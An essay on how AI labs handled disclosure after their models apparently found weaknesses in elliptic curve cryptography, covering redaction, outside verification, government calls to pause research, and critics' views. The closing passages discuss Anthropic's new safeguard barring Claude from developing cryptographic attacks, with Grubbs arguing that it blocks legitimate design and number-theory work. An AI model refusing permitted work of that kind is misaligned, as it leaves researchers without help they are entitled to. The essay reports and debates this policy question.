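AI companies recently had to decide what to withhold about a result that could clearly cause harm. The result is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, rather than machine learning. It is still a useful comparison because the missing detail is a new idea that no search over settings would find, and because AI models helped find it.

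The same companies had earlier published other findings in this field. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected a system in use, so delaying publication would not have protected anyone.

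The later findings did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, and two other government offices said in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name the affected algorithms.

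Outsiders started inferring the missing details within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the government's published advice on which algorithms to replace that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. Valsorda had taken it as a clue that the advice still allowed certain larger keys, but Hurst pointed out that the NSA had already specified those keys in earlier guidance and would have listed them with or without a new attack.

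Valsorda seems to have been at least roughly right. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report of 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. The press therefore did not name the affected family of algorithms until five days after the first announcement, and the method has not become public.

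Naming the target was hard to avoid, because defenders can't replace a weak algorithm unless someone tells them which one it is. Attackers learn where to look from the same advice, but they learn much less about how the attack works. Naming the target while withholding the method therefore gives up part of the secret, but probably the less valuable part.

The *New York Times* account also gives a rough idea of how long the secret might last against a strong competitor. According to its sources, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI didn't know of Anthropic's result, two laboratories reached the same new idea within perhaps a couple of months of each other. If it did know, the replication would be an example of how much it helps to learn that something is possible. It isn't clear from the public reports whether OpenAI knew. A group with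 weaker models would presumably need longer.

The need for computing power may give some protection even if the idea gets out. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Leaving a method out of a publication does not prevent theft, so the companies' security matters as much as their decision to withhold the method.

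### Can outsiders check what they cannot see?

Readers have to take a redacted result on trust, but past machine learning results give them reasons for doubt. Several recommender methods looked strong until Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had the code and data to test them. A safety redaction could hide a weak comparison from readers, and the laboratory might not have noticed the weakness either.

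Defenders of redaction can reply that some claims can be checked without the method. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, distinguishes full attacks from subtle ones. The attack on HAWK recovers secret keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see that it works. A laboratory keeping such code private could still prove its claim by forging a signature for a key that outsiders chose. The AES result only makes an existing attack somewhat faster, which is much harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to judge whether the theorem matches the intended claim.

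Most machine learning claims are more like the second case. Outsiders can test a hosted model's accuracy, but to find out whether a particular training step caused the improvement, someone has to repeat the training. The laboratory could show everything to a few vetted replicators, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes. This seems reasonable for a single laboratory with a handful of sensitive papers, but the flu case suggests that it gets much harder when many institutions in different countries have a claim to see the material.

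### Does secrecy weaken the defence?

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that secrecy about the cryptography findings left the public and most security specialists to rely on rumours. As he understands it, the experts who knew the details had promised not to talk. One technology executive advised people to assume that two major families of algorithms were affected, while a former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian worries that organisations will panic and rush to replace their systems, which costs more than a planned change and can itself cause failures.

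The best reply is that defenders often need to know what to do more than they need to know why. Hurst makes this point even though he disagrees with Valsorda about the weakness. Both want organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect the official post-quantum standards. Withholding details is much easier to justify when defenders can protect themselves without those details. Many AI risks have no such ready replacement, and people developing a defence from scratch may need to study the attack.

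Whether the delay is long enough then depends on how much time defenders need. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If attackers need longer than that to find the weakness, withholding the details will have given those two companies enough time, though other organisations may take years. Even then, later upgrades can't protect messages that have already been copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted messages to read once they can.

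### Withholding results or slowing research

Governments and companies can go further than redaction and restrict the research itself. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and proposed security clearances for anyone who continues it. The NSA has since denied that it wants to slow technological progress.

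Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts the first policy and rejects the second. A cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, she considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to fix them. But she argues that cryptography is trustworthy only because researchers keep attacking it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research would then leave defenders ignorant without stopping their adversaries. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

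Past replications mostly support her view on containment. Capable groups reproduced GPT-2, AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1's training within months of hearing about them. But those groups knew what to aim for because the original laboratories had announced it. A pause on research keeps both the announcement and the method from getting out, so it could delay others longer than redaction would. Whether that delay is worth the loss to defenders depends on how close the adversaries already are, and the people who know most about that don't publish it.

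In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) objects to a newer kind of restriction. On 8 December he wrote that Anthropic had just barred its customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The company expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but concedes they may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory. Grubbs argues that engineers need these models to understand the weaknesses in current cryptography and build replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small firms and academics get none.

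A small share of all sessions could still be a large share of the sessions that cryptographers run, so the 0.006% doesn't answer his objection. The safeguards do address a gap in ordinary redaction, since a reader can ask an agent to work out whatever the paper leaves out. If the agent refuses, the reader has to find the missing idea without it or use another developer's model. The protection therefore depends on whether other developers with equally capable models also refuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States do this research too.
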